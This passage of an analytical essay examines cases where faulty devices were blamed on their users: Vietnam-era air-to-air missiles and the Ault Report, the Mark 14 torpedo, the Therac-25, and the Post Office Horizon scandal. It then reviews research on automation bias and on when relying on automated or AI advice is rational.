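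The launch zone also moved while the pilot waited. A Sparrow took about 5.2 seconds to launch. It took 3.8 seconds for the radar to settle and the aircraft and missile to exchange data, and another 1.4 seconds passed between the trigger squeeze and the launch. Two fighters closing at 200 metres a second would cover just over a kilometre in that time, more than the missile's minimum range of roughly 900 metres. A pilot who began an attack inside the launch zone could therefore be too close for the missile to work by the time it launched.

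Pilots could not have memorised all the limits, because the data on them were incomplete. Ault's team asked the Navy to pay for complete envelopes for the versions of the Sparrow and Sidewinder then in use, and said that more data were needed on how the limits changed with altitude and with a turning target.

American rules led crews to take these difficult shots. Pilots usually had to identify a target by eye before firing, to avoid hitting their own side. This sacrificed the Sparrow's main advantage, its ability to attack from several miles away, and led to the close, turning fights that suited it least. General William Momyer, who commanded Air Force operations in Vietnam, wrote after the war that the restriction had prevented many kills. It may also have saved some American aircraft, which a table of missile failures does not show.

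All of this suggests that 0.68 understates how well the aircrew performed, but it could also overstate it. A missile fired slightly too late or at too sharp an angle misses, and without telemetry an investigator could easily have blamed bad guidance. If combat crews had been inside the envelope only half the time, like the pilots on the range, the aircrew's share of the gap between combat results and perfection would rise from 19 to 34 per cent. But with the total fixed at 0.13, the equipment would then have worked slightly better in combat than in fleet tests at home. That is hard to believe, so half is probably too low a figure for the aircrew as a whole.

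There is other evidence that guidance was poor. An Air Force team that went to Southeast Asia in 1966 examined 13 Sparrow launches made within three weeks. One destroyed a MiG, the Soviet-built fighter that North Vietnam flew. Four of the failures followed launches under ideal conditions, so in those cases the device failed inside its envelope.

Nobody recorded how many of the aircrew failures a better cockpit would have prevented. If it was two thirds, the aircrew's own success rate would be 0.89, and their share of the drop from fleet tests to combat would fall from 61 per cent to 13 per cent. The other 48 percentage points would shift to the computer and the cockpit. The true proportion could well be lower, but it would have to be very low for 61 per cent to be an accurate measure of pilots' mistakes.

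Ault's organisation of the work reflects the same difficulty. He asked one group to examine both whether aircrew understood the system and whether its designers had configured it properly for air combat. That group's proposals made up about $41 million of the estimated $63 million initial cost of all the review's recommendations.

### The "in-envelope" indicator

One proposal was to tell pilots when they could fire. VX-4 was already testing a range meter that pilots could read without looking down. The Ault Report recommended installing it in every F-4 and F-8, the Navy's other main fighter, and "possibly" adding an "in-envelope" indicator.

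The indicator would have advised the pilot without preventing a shot, unlike the launch locks on some later weapons. The F-4's analogue computers could not work out the launch zone for a low, turning fight, so an indicator that relied on them would often have been wrong. Ault's team therefore also recommended a digital computer for the F-4J. Some pilots who trusted a bad indicator would have fired when they should have waited or passed up good shots.

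Assuming a perfect indicator could have prevented two thirds of aircrew failures, it would have raised the Sparrow's success rate from 0.13 to 0.17. That gain is modest, but it is about two thirds of what a perfect aircrew could have achieved, and it would not have required every pilot to be exceptional.

Training was the other way to keep pilots inside the envelope. Ault's team thought that much of the Navy's air combat practice had been wasted, because it taught pilots to manoeuvre behind an opponent but not to recognise when a missile would work from there. A pilot without feedback could repeat the same error for years, so the team wanted instrumented ranges on both coasts, where pilots could learn after each simulated shot whether the missile would have worked.

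It also recommended that pilots fire more real missiles. Scarbro (2019), in *Improve F/A-18 Super Hornet Training and Readiness with More Missiles*, calculates that this meant two missiles for each F-4 pilot in initial training and four a year afterwards. By 2019 Navy student pilots fired none, and squadrons fired about one missile a year for every eight pilots. Simulators explain part of the difference, but Scarbro, a naval officer, argues that they do not prepare a pilot for everything. A Navy pilot who shot down a Syrian Su-22 knew to expect a long delay before the missile left the aircraft because he had fired one in training.

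Scarbro counts 44 per cent of the combat sorties that Navy F-4s flew in the period before the Ault Report as air-to-air and 52 per cent as air-to-ground. Ault's team believed that this double role had weakened crews' skill in air combat. Squadrons did not choose their missions, so if the team was right, some of the 0.68 is attributable to the commanders who assigned them.

### Topgun and the Air Force's equipment

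The two services drew different conclusions from the war. The Navy opened its Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, at Miramar in late 1968. Instructors flew small, agile aircraft that behaved like MiGs, and taught F-4 crews to use their missiles against them. Angevine reports that by mid-1972 more than 200 airmen had trained there and returned to teach their squadrons.

Ault's figures were only part of the reason for the school. F-8 pilots had developed their own dogfighting training before the war, and Angevine notes that some of them were sent to "help" with the report. The school's advocates may have been right, but they had wanted one regardless of the figures, and plans for it existed by the time the report recommended it.

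The Air Force concluded, with some reason, that its problem was mainly technical. The Red Baron analysts had found that many Air Force losses came when MiG-21s attacked from behind almost unseen, and skill in manoeuvre is of little use to a pilot who does not know he is under attack. But Air Force training was also weak. From 1954 to 1962, a standard six-month training cycle included more than 100 air-to-ground missions and only six air-to-air missions. Safety rules later kept pilots from practising hard manoeuvres or flying against unfamiliar types of aircraft.

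Some of the new equipment made the operator's task harder. In 1967 the Air Force replaced the Sidewinder on its latest F-4s with the Falcon, another heat-seeking missile. The Falcon carried so little coolant for its sensor that it would not work unless the pilot fired it within two minutes of arming it. A pilot risked wasting the missile by arming it early, but waiting meant handling switches in the middle of a fight. Someone filling in an accident form might record either outcome as pilot error, but the Air Force gave up on the missile in less than three months and went back to the Sidewinder.

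The gun was a better idea because it gave F-4 pilots a weapon against targets directly ahead that were inside the missiles' minimum range. Pilots scored four kills the first eight times they used the gun, which was then carried in a pod under the aircraft. The F-4E had a built-in gun, but only 72 of these aircraft had reached Southeast Asia by mid-1971.

### Kill ratios before and after

Large-scale air combat stopped in 1968 and resumed in 1972, which gives something like a before-and-after comparison. These are Angevine's figures for MiGs shot down and American aircraft lost:

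| | Last phase of the earlier campaign | January 1972 to January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 9 for 6 (1.5 to 1) | 24 for 2 (12 to 1) |
| Air Force | 27 for 24 (1.1 to 1) | 48 for 24 (2 to 1) |

The earlier period runs from October 1967 to October 1968 for the Navy, but only to March 1968 for the Air Force. The figures for it are doubtful, because Angevine also says that the two services together shot down 24 MiGs between July 1967 and March 1968, fewer than the 27 he gives the Air Force alone for part of that time. Whether the Air Force's ratio had declined by 1972, as he says, depends on the starting point. The 1972 ratio was about level with the 2.1 to 1 that both services together achieved from 1965 to 1968, and better than the Air Force's own result in the last months of that period.

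The Navy's improvement is large on any count. If its chances had stayed the same, a contrast as strong as that between 9 kills for 6 losses and 24 kills for 2 losses would occur by luck only about once in 30 times. But that calculation treats each kill and loss as independent, and Navy crews made eight of their 24 kills on a single day, 10 May 1972. The ratio is also fragile, since two more losses would have halved it to 6 to 1.

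A kill ratio measures something different from the aircrew row in Ault's table. It goes up when pilots avoid being shot down, even if their own missiles do no better. For evidence about the missiles, it is more useful to look at kills per missile fired:

| Missile | Period | Fired | Kills | Kills per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, all versions | 1965–68 | about 330 | about 27 | 8% |
| Sparrow AIM-7E-2 | 1968–73 | 281 | 34 | 12% |
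| Sidewinder AIM-9B | 1965–68 | | | 15% |
| Sidewinder AIM-9J (Air Force) | September to December 1972 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Sidewinder AIM-9G (Navy) | 1972 | 50 | 23 | 46% |

The AIM-7E-2, the "dogfight" Sparrow, had a shorter minimum range and a better chance of hitting a turning target, but it improved only a little on its predecessors. *FLASHBACK* (Duddy, 2025), an Air Force historian's account, concludes that wartime changes to missile design did not improve results significantly. That conclusion is fair for the Sparrow and the Air Force's Sidewinders, but the Navy's AIM-9G did about three times as well as the AIM-9B.

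It is impossible to say how much of that was due to the missile and how much to the crew. Only the Navy had both the AIM-9G and Topgun. The Air Force asked for the missile, but its launchers and electronics were incompatible with it, so there is no record of how well crews without Topgun training would have done with it. The AIM-9J had also done well in highly controlled tests.

Topgun affected which missile crews used. Its instructors told them to avoid the Sparrow, and the Navy made 23 of its 24 kills in 1972 and early 1973 with Sidewinders. In the Air Force, many crews still thought the Sparrow was the better weapon, and it accounted for 30 of the service's 48 kills. At its usual success rate, the AIM-7E-2 Sparrow would have brought down about six aircraft in 50 shots, compared with the 23 brought down by the AIM-9G Sidewinder. The comparison is rough because the two missiles suit different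 firing positions. Learning to avoid the Sparrow probably helped crews more than learning to handle it perfectly would have, since on Ault's figures perfect handling would have added only three successes in 50 attempts.

This gain is hard to divide between the device and its operators. The device failed less often, but crews had to choose it, and instructors had to know enough about the failure record to recommend it.

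### Warning, experience and the enemy

Crews in 1972 also had better information about where the enemy was. Controllers on the Navy's radar ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, which used the call sign Red Crown, warned pilots of approaching MiGs. The controllers had trained extensively for air combat and worked closely with Topgun graduates. The ships covered the coast, where the Navy mostly flew, much better than the area inland.

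The Air Force got a comparable service only in the summer of 1972. Teaball, a control centre in Thailand, combined radar with intercepted North Vietnamese radio traffic and told pilots where MiGs were. From then until the end of the war, the Air Force's kill ratio was almost 4 to 1, according to Angevine. It lost six aircraft to MiGs in that period, which implies a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 earlier in the year. The Air Force had made no general change to its training, so better warning may explain much of the improvement. But Teaball arrived after two especially bad months, and the ratio might have recovered somewhat without it.

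Teaball often broke down, and at least three of the six losses happened while it was not working. That looks like strong evidence that warnings helped, although the evidence would be weaker if the system was down half the time. Comparing loss rates directly would require the number of missions flown with and without it.

The Navy's crews were also more experienced. The Air Force did not require any pilot to serve a second tour in Southeast Asia until every pilot had served one, so it had to train pilots quickly. The average fighter pilot's experience in his type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 by June 1968. Navy crews returned for several cruises. Some of the difference credited to Topgun may therefore be due to the Navy's policy of keeping experienced pilots in combat, which hurt their morale.

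North Vietnamese choices also affected the figures. After heavy losses to the Navy in May 1972, North Vietnamese pilots concentrated more on Air Force formations. On 10 May the Navy had also jammed the radio links that these pilots relied on for instructions from the ground. Losing those instructions makes a pilot easier to shoot down, regardless of how his opponent was trained.

Navy Phantoms made 60 per cent of their kills in the last two years of the war, which Scarbro takes as proof of Ault's case. This is weak evidence, because the figure also depends on how many MiGs came up to fight. Angevine makes a better case for training. He reports that Air Force F-4 crews, who had no institutional motive to flatter the Navy, gave its training as the first reason for its higher ratio when interviewed after the war. Navy airmen back from a second tour said that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun,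 only these guys weren't half as good." Training very probably helped, and may have been the largest single cause of the Navy's advantage. The figures cannot show how much of the rise from 1.5 to 12 was due to training, because better missiles and closer work with controllers came at the same time.

The Air Force eventually adopted the Navy's approach. In October 1972 it set up its first squadron to imitate enemy aircraft in training, but this came too late to affect the war. Research showed that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions. In 1975 Air Force officers used this finding to argue for Red Flag, a series of exercises meant to give crews the experience of those missions without the danger.

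Even with better training, the services still needed a better missile. The Ault Report had warned that its recommendations would not turn missiles designed to shoot down bombers into true dogfight missiles, which would require a new design. After the war, the two services began developing a new missile to overcome the Sparrow's faults. That programme ultimately produced the AIM-120, according to Duddy.

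## Faulty devices whose users were blamed

American submarines in the Second World War carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which failed far more often than the Sparrow's motor did. It had three separate faults, and the Navy took until September 1943 to correct them all. For much of that time, the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for the weapon, blamed submarine captains for the poor results, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

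### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. A torpedo controls its depth by measuring water pressure, and the designers had put the Mark 14's sensor in the tapering tail, where water flowing past lowers the pressure. The low reading made the depth gear steer the torpedo down. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, at a spot where the reading was low by almost the same amount, so the two instruments agreed. Frederick Milford explains in a history for the Naval Submarine League that testing the recorder in a tank of still water would not have exposed the error, which arises only when the torpedo is moving.

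Newport also fitted test torpedoes with heads lighter than the real warhead, so that they would float at the end of a run and the Navy could reuse them. In fleet exercises, captains set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging it, and nobody measured how far under they went.

*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's own wartime history by Rowland and Boyd (1953), describes an early warning from a 1938 practice in which half of a destroyer command's torpedoes failed to work properly. Many surfaced with mud on their heads after running in 90 feet of water. The officer the bureau sent to investigate paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

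Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested a depth error of four feet, but the bureau did not tell the submarine commands until the following spring. On 20 June 1942 submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through fishing nets and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The bureau criticised the method, but accepted a figure of ten feet in August after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened.

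Once captains corrected the depth, more torpedoes reached their targets and a second fault became visible. The Mark 6 exploder was supposed to detect a steel hull by its effect on the Earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where a ship has no armour. The warhead often exploded too early, as much as 50 feet from the ship, which could look like a hit through a periscope.

The bureau had kept the exploder so secret that the fleet did not receive any until the summer of 1941. The Naval Submarine League's *A NEW PERSPECTIVE* reports that live testing of the exploder consisted of two shots at an old submarine in 1926, and only one succeeded. Most later tests took place at about the same magnetic latitude. The Earth's field slopes steeply at Newport but is much flatter near the equator, where this kind of exploder works less well. In 1939 the Newport station reported unexplained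 early explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes and told the bureau that the station's engineers were not testing the device properly.

During the war, submariners thought that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau's analysts put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. The combat reports that the bureau analysed were unreliable, partly because of how the Navy treated captains who distrusted the exploder. Tyrell Jacobs of the submarine *Sargo* disconnected the magnetic feature on his first war patrol and got into considerable trouble for it. Many others waited until they were out of sight of land and then did the same, as NavWeaps relates. A captain who had done this secretly could hardly report how the exploder performed without it. The commander of the Pacific Fleet ordered his submarines to disconnect the feature on 24 June 1943, 18 months after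 Jacobs. (*Torpedoes* gives the date as 24 July, but the other naval histories have June.)

The remaining fault was in the contact exploder, which was supposed to work when the torpedo struck the hull. Its firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. The same mechanism had worked at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 travelled at 46 knots, which almost doubled the forces on impact. These forces could bend the pin's guides and make the pin miss the detonating caps. They were greatest when the torpedo hit the ship squarely, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

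On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker. Two of the first four exploded and stopped the ship. In his report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, the captain described firing the last nine one by one at the stationary ship. All nine hit without exploding. He wrote "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this" about one that jumped clear of the water after striking the hull.

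He took his sixteenth torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it. Submariners there then fired three torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, and one failed to explode. They took it apart and found the bent guides. They also dropped warheads without explosive onto steel plates from about 90 feet, so that they would hit at the torpedo's speed, and about 70 per cent of the exploders failed when the warheads landed squarely. Lighter parts solved the problem.

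### How each torpedo fault hid the next

A fault at one stage can show itself only in the shots that reach that stage. Suppose that captains aim 100 torpedoes perfectly, but 60 run under the target. Of the other 40, four explode early, 18 hit without exploding and 18 work. If the Navy then corrects the depth, all 100 reach the target, and at the same rates ten explode early, 45 are duds and 45 work. The torpedo is two and a half times as effective, but captains also have two and a half times as many exploder failures to complain about. (These figures are invented.)

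Faults could also cancel each other out. Some torpedoes that captains had aimed at a ship's side ran underneath it by mistake. The magnetic exploder then went off and damaged the ship, so the captain would have reported a success.

The bureau's confidence therefore had some basis. In mid-1943 a report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor listed over 600 hits from more than 1,800 torpedoes fired and only nine contact exploder failures, as many as *Tinosa*'s crew saw in one morning. But submarines made 40 per cent of their attacks from periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to see what had happened to a torpedo.

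The bureau could also point to differences between captains. Some reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others in the same theatre hit with fewer than 10 per cent. Part of this difference was luck. If every torpedo had a one-in-three chance of hitting, a captain who fired ten would miss with all of them about once in 58 patrols and hit with seven or more about once in 51. In 180 such patrols, which would use 1,800 torpedoes, luck alone should produce about three of each. Skill probably explains much of the rest, because the captain had to estimate the target's course and speed. But these differences don't show that the torpedoes worked, because a captain's record can reflect both poor aim and a faulty exploder.

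### The Therac-25

Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

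The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a beam about 100 times as strong, which passed through a metal target and a filter before it reached the patient. Without the target and filter in place, the strong beam could kill. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied mainly on software.

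In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit. She changed it to "e" for electrons and pressed return to move quickly through the other entries. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for changes to the prescription only during the first part of that time, so it missed her correction. The equipment moved into position for electrons while the beam remained set for X-rays.

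The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) but probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the machine's dose detectors, so the console showed only 6 units of the 202 that the operator had requested, along with the message "Malfunction 54". She pressed "P" for proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she couldn't see or hear the patient. He was trying to get off the table when the second dose hit him, and he died five months later.

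Operators normally responded to a minor stoppage by pressing "P", which restarted the treatment and could be used up to five times in a row. The console identified many malfunctions only by a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

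An operator who presses "P" after every stoppage has a catch rate of zero, so her approval adds no safety. Looking carefully at the console would not have helped in Tyler, because it showed that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, which was a reason to continue. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the console showed "no dose" after each of five attempts, but an AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

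Clearer messages would not have prevented the worst of the harm, though. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue", and a second accident in Tyler supports their view. Three weeks after the first, the same operator made the same quick correction while treating another patient. When the machine stopped, she heard him moaning over the repaired intercom and ran to help. He died from that single exposure. A good warning would have spared some patients repeated doses and might have led a hospital to stop using the machine sooner.

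AECL mostly disbelieved the hospitals instead of blaming their operators. It told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused a patient's injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew about the accident in Hamilton. Staff in Yakima looked for other explanations and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks on her skin. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction in a day of tests and suggested an electrical fault at the hospital. An independent firm found no such fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use four days before the second accident.

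Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. They discovered that the fault depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

### The Horizon accounts

Sub-postmasters, who ran branches of the UK Post Office, kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, they often had only their word that something had gone wrong. The Post Office held them responsible, and courts convicted many of them based on the system's figures. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that hundreds were wrongly prosecuted and that more than 13 people may have killed themselves. According to the law blog obiterj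 (2025), the High Court gave its main judgment on Horizon's reliability in December 2019, and Parliament passed an Act to quash convictions in 2024.

In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, linked the harm to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon". Automation bias may explain part of this harm, but not all of it. The Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the inquiry's finding that several senior people at the Post Office knew about bugs in the system yet "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Those people were not over-relying on Horizon, since they were hiding faults they knew about. Judges and juries may have relied on it too much, but they could consider only the evidence that the parties gave them.

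### Why tests and complaints failed to expose the faults

In all three cases, people checked the device against something that had the same error. Newport's depth recorder misread the pressure in the same way as the torpedo, and the Therac-25's beam overwhelmed the detectors that measured its dose. The Post Office judged sub-postmasters' denials against Horizon's records. More checks of the same kind would have made people more confident but no more likely to find the fault. A fishing net was cruder than Newport's recorder, but it could check the torpedo's depth independently because it did not measure pressure.

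Realistic testing was expensive. A torpedo cost about $10,000 in the 1930s, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and a live test destroyed it. In mid-1943 Admiral William Blandy, the head of the bureau, told Newport that much of its wartime work should have been done years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. He banned the bureau from adopting any torpedo device that had not passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

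AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

Disbelieving one complaint makes the next easier to dismiss. If AECL had recorded the injury in Hamilton as a probable overdose instead of attributing it to a faulty switch, the injury in Yakima would have looked like part of a pattern. AECL said that its repair to the switch had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and the physicist in Yakima later cited this claim as a reason the hospital had not suspected an overdose. Users could not easily correct the record, because each hospital or submarine saw only its own failures.

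### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to a failure can take the blame for a system they had little control over. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings they had suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission identified wider problems at the plant, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

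The commission's statement may well be true, but it depends on correcting the operators' actions first. With an accurate water gauge, the same operators might have left the pumps running, and the accident would also have been minor. As with the shares of a failure record, how much is attributed to the operators and how much to the device depends on which is corrected first.

Elish says she does not aim to offer new insight into what caused the accidents, and she accepts that the operators made this one worse. Her concept therefore explains who gets blamed, and it would apply equally whether an operator was partly at fault or not at fault. The Navy, for example, blamed submarine captains who aimed well along with those who aimed badly.

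Blame does not always fall on the operator. German torpedoes had almost the same three faults as American ones, and the head of the German Navy had four senior officers court-martialled and convicted, according to the Naval Submarine League's history. The pattern of blaming the user fits the sub-postmasters closely. It fits the Therac-25 less well, because AECL spent most of its effort denying that any overdose had happened.

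### Signs of a device fault

If a device caused the failures, skilled crews should fail about as often as unskilled ones. *Wahoo* was one of the Navy's most successful submarines, but in August 1943 it fired ten torpedoes in nine attacks and did no damage, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Wahoo (SS 238)*. Poor aim is unlikely to explain that result, given the crew's earlier success.

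The comparison has to cover only what happened after a torpedo struck, because captains differed greatly in how often they hit. Skill can even make a device fault worse, as it did for captains who hit ships squarely and for the fast typist in Tyler. Inexperience can too. Fuses on the University of Chicago's Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students began to use it. A physicist there traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing entries, which triggered the same software error as in Tyler. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's separate circuits kept the beam off. Some users may therefore have far more failures than others even when the fault lies entirely in the device.

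Failures that recur in a controlled test are stronger evidence of a device fault, because the testers can remove the operator's judgement. Nobody could blame a captain's aim for a torpedo that hit a cliff and did not explode. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the device works. AECL's engineers ran the Therac-25 for a day without typing fast enough to trigger the fault, and inspectors examined *Tinosa*'s last torpedo without testing it on impact.

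If retraining operators brings no improvement, that also points to a fault in the device. Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to design torpedoes, commanded submarines in the South West Pacific, outside the Pacific Fleet's chain of command. He kept the magnetic exploder in use after the fleet gave it up, hoping that careful handling and maintenance would make it reliable. Torpedoes still exploded early too often, and his command eventually abandoned the exploder as well.

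An improvement after retraining does not prove that the users were at fault, because people can learn to work around a faulty device. From August 1942, captains got good results from torpedoes that ran too deep by setting them ten feet shallower than the depth they wanted. Better instructions solved the problem for the time being, although the captains had not caused it.

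## Why people accept wrong advice

The Therac-25's console gave its operators little warning, but people also accept wrong advice when the evidence against it is plainly visible. Psychologists have proposed several causes of this automation bias, and more than one may apply in a given case.

### Proposed causes

The simplest reason people accept wrong advice is that the aid has usually been right. An operator who has checked an aid 50 times and found it right every time learns that checking achieves nothing and checks less. Other work can also reduce checking by drawing attention away. A nurse with six patients has less time to question a program's reading of one of them.

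Operators may also give an aid's advice more weight than their own observations because they treat the aid as an authority, though it is doubtful that machines have more authority than human advisers. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which physicians reading chest X-rays did about 40 per cent worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. Those physicians seem to have deferred to advice in general.

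Finally, operators may feel that they share responsibility with the aid and so try less hard, as people often do in groups. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes research in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained the problem mainly through attention. Researchers had usually treated complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, separately from automation bias, which concerns decisions, but they argued that the two overlap. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If an operator shifts attention away from a reliable aid and nothing goes wrong, that encourages a further shift. When the aid does fail, the operator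 no longer has the information needed to notice.

On this account, an operator can look at the right instrument and still miss what it shows. Shin mentions a study in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked radiologists to search the scan for nodules. 83 per cent of the radiologists failed to report the gorilla, although many had looked straight at it. A log showing that an operator opened the right screen is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the advice.

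### Skitka's simulated flights

The best-known experiment on automation bias appears in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka's NASA report gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

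The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions at six others. Participants with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Participants with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The published abstract states that participants without the monitor outperformed those who had it. This is true only of the events that the monitor got wrong:

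| Average correct responses | With monitor | Without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the monitor got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events the monitor got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. It makes the unaided group look better than it should, because its members received no instructions and so could not follow a wrong one. Even so, the monitor improved the overall score, because participants gained about 11 events with it and lost about six. They would have been better off without it only if an error on one of the 12 events mattered more than 1.8 times as much as an error on one of the 88. That could easily be true in a cockpit, where the one warning that fails to sound may be the most important.

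The monitor was 94 per cent reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, but the participants estimated each figure at about 82 per cent on average. Because they underestimated its reliability, excessive trust in the device does not easily explain why they followed most of its wrong instructions.

Shared responsibility fits the results better. People who agreed that the monitor let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions (1 would be a perfect match). But these figures come from only 39 people, who filled in the questionnaire after the flights. Someone who had stopped watching the gauges might have agreed with the statement because it described what had happened.

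### When reliance is rational

Heavy reliance on an aid that is nearly always right can be perfectly sensible. A check is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

*e* × *q* × *H* > *t*

Let *e* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* the harm the error would do and *t* the time a check takes. Suppose a check takes five minutes and reveals half of all errors. If the aid is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, finding one error takes 20 checks on average, or 100 minutes. If it is wrong in 2 per cent, finding one takes 100 checks, or more than eight hours. A hospital might accept that much checking to find a missed brain haemorrhage, but not to correct a misspelt address.

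An operator who checks less as the aid improves may be doing what a good manager would want. Reliance counts as bias only when it is unwarranted, so a high rate of accepted errors does not by itself prove bias. The time available for checking also varies. A radiologist can often spare five minutes, while a Patriot missile crew may have only seconds.

This defence is hard to apply to the students in Skitka's study. They could check a gauge by glancing at another part of the same screen, and the group with the aid did no better at the joystick task, so any attention they saved did not improve their flying. However, the students had little at stake, and even a glance takes some effort.

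Doctors' use of advice looks more reasonable in Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*. In this experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images in each round.

The weight of advice, a common measure of influence, is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first says 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program's estimate had almost as much influence as the pathologist's own. They call this anchoring, a bias towards information already seen, but they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5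 is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice. By that standard, the pathologists used the program about as much as they should have, and their overall accuracy improved.

Rosbach and colleagues found that experts changed a correct first assessment after wrong advice from a program at a rate of about 7 per cent, within the range of 6 to 11 per cent found in earlier medical studies. Some of these reversals might have happened without the program, because experts who judge the same image twice do not always reach the same answer. A comparison group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how many.

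Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The pathologists also relied on the program more when they were short of time, as the attentional account predicts. More experienced participants relied on it less.

### Knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether reliance depends on how much people know about AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures showed aircraft from their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. They answered, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described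 as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, those with a moderate amount after 25 per cent, and those with the most after 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They think that a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more.

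The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. It includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop to 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Very few respondents knew much about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice.

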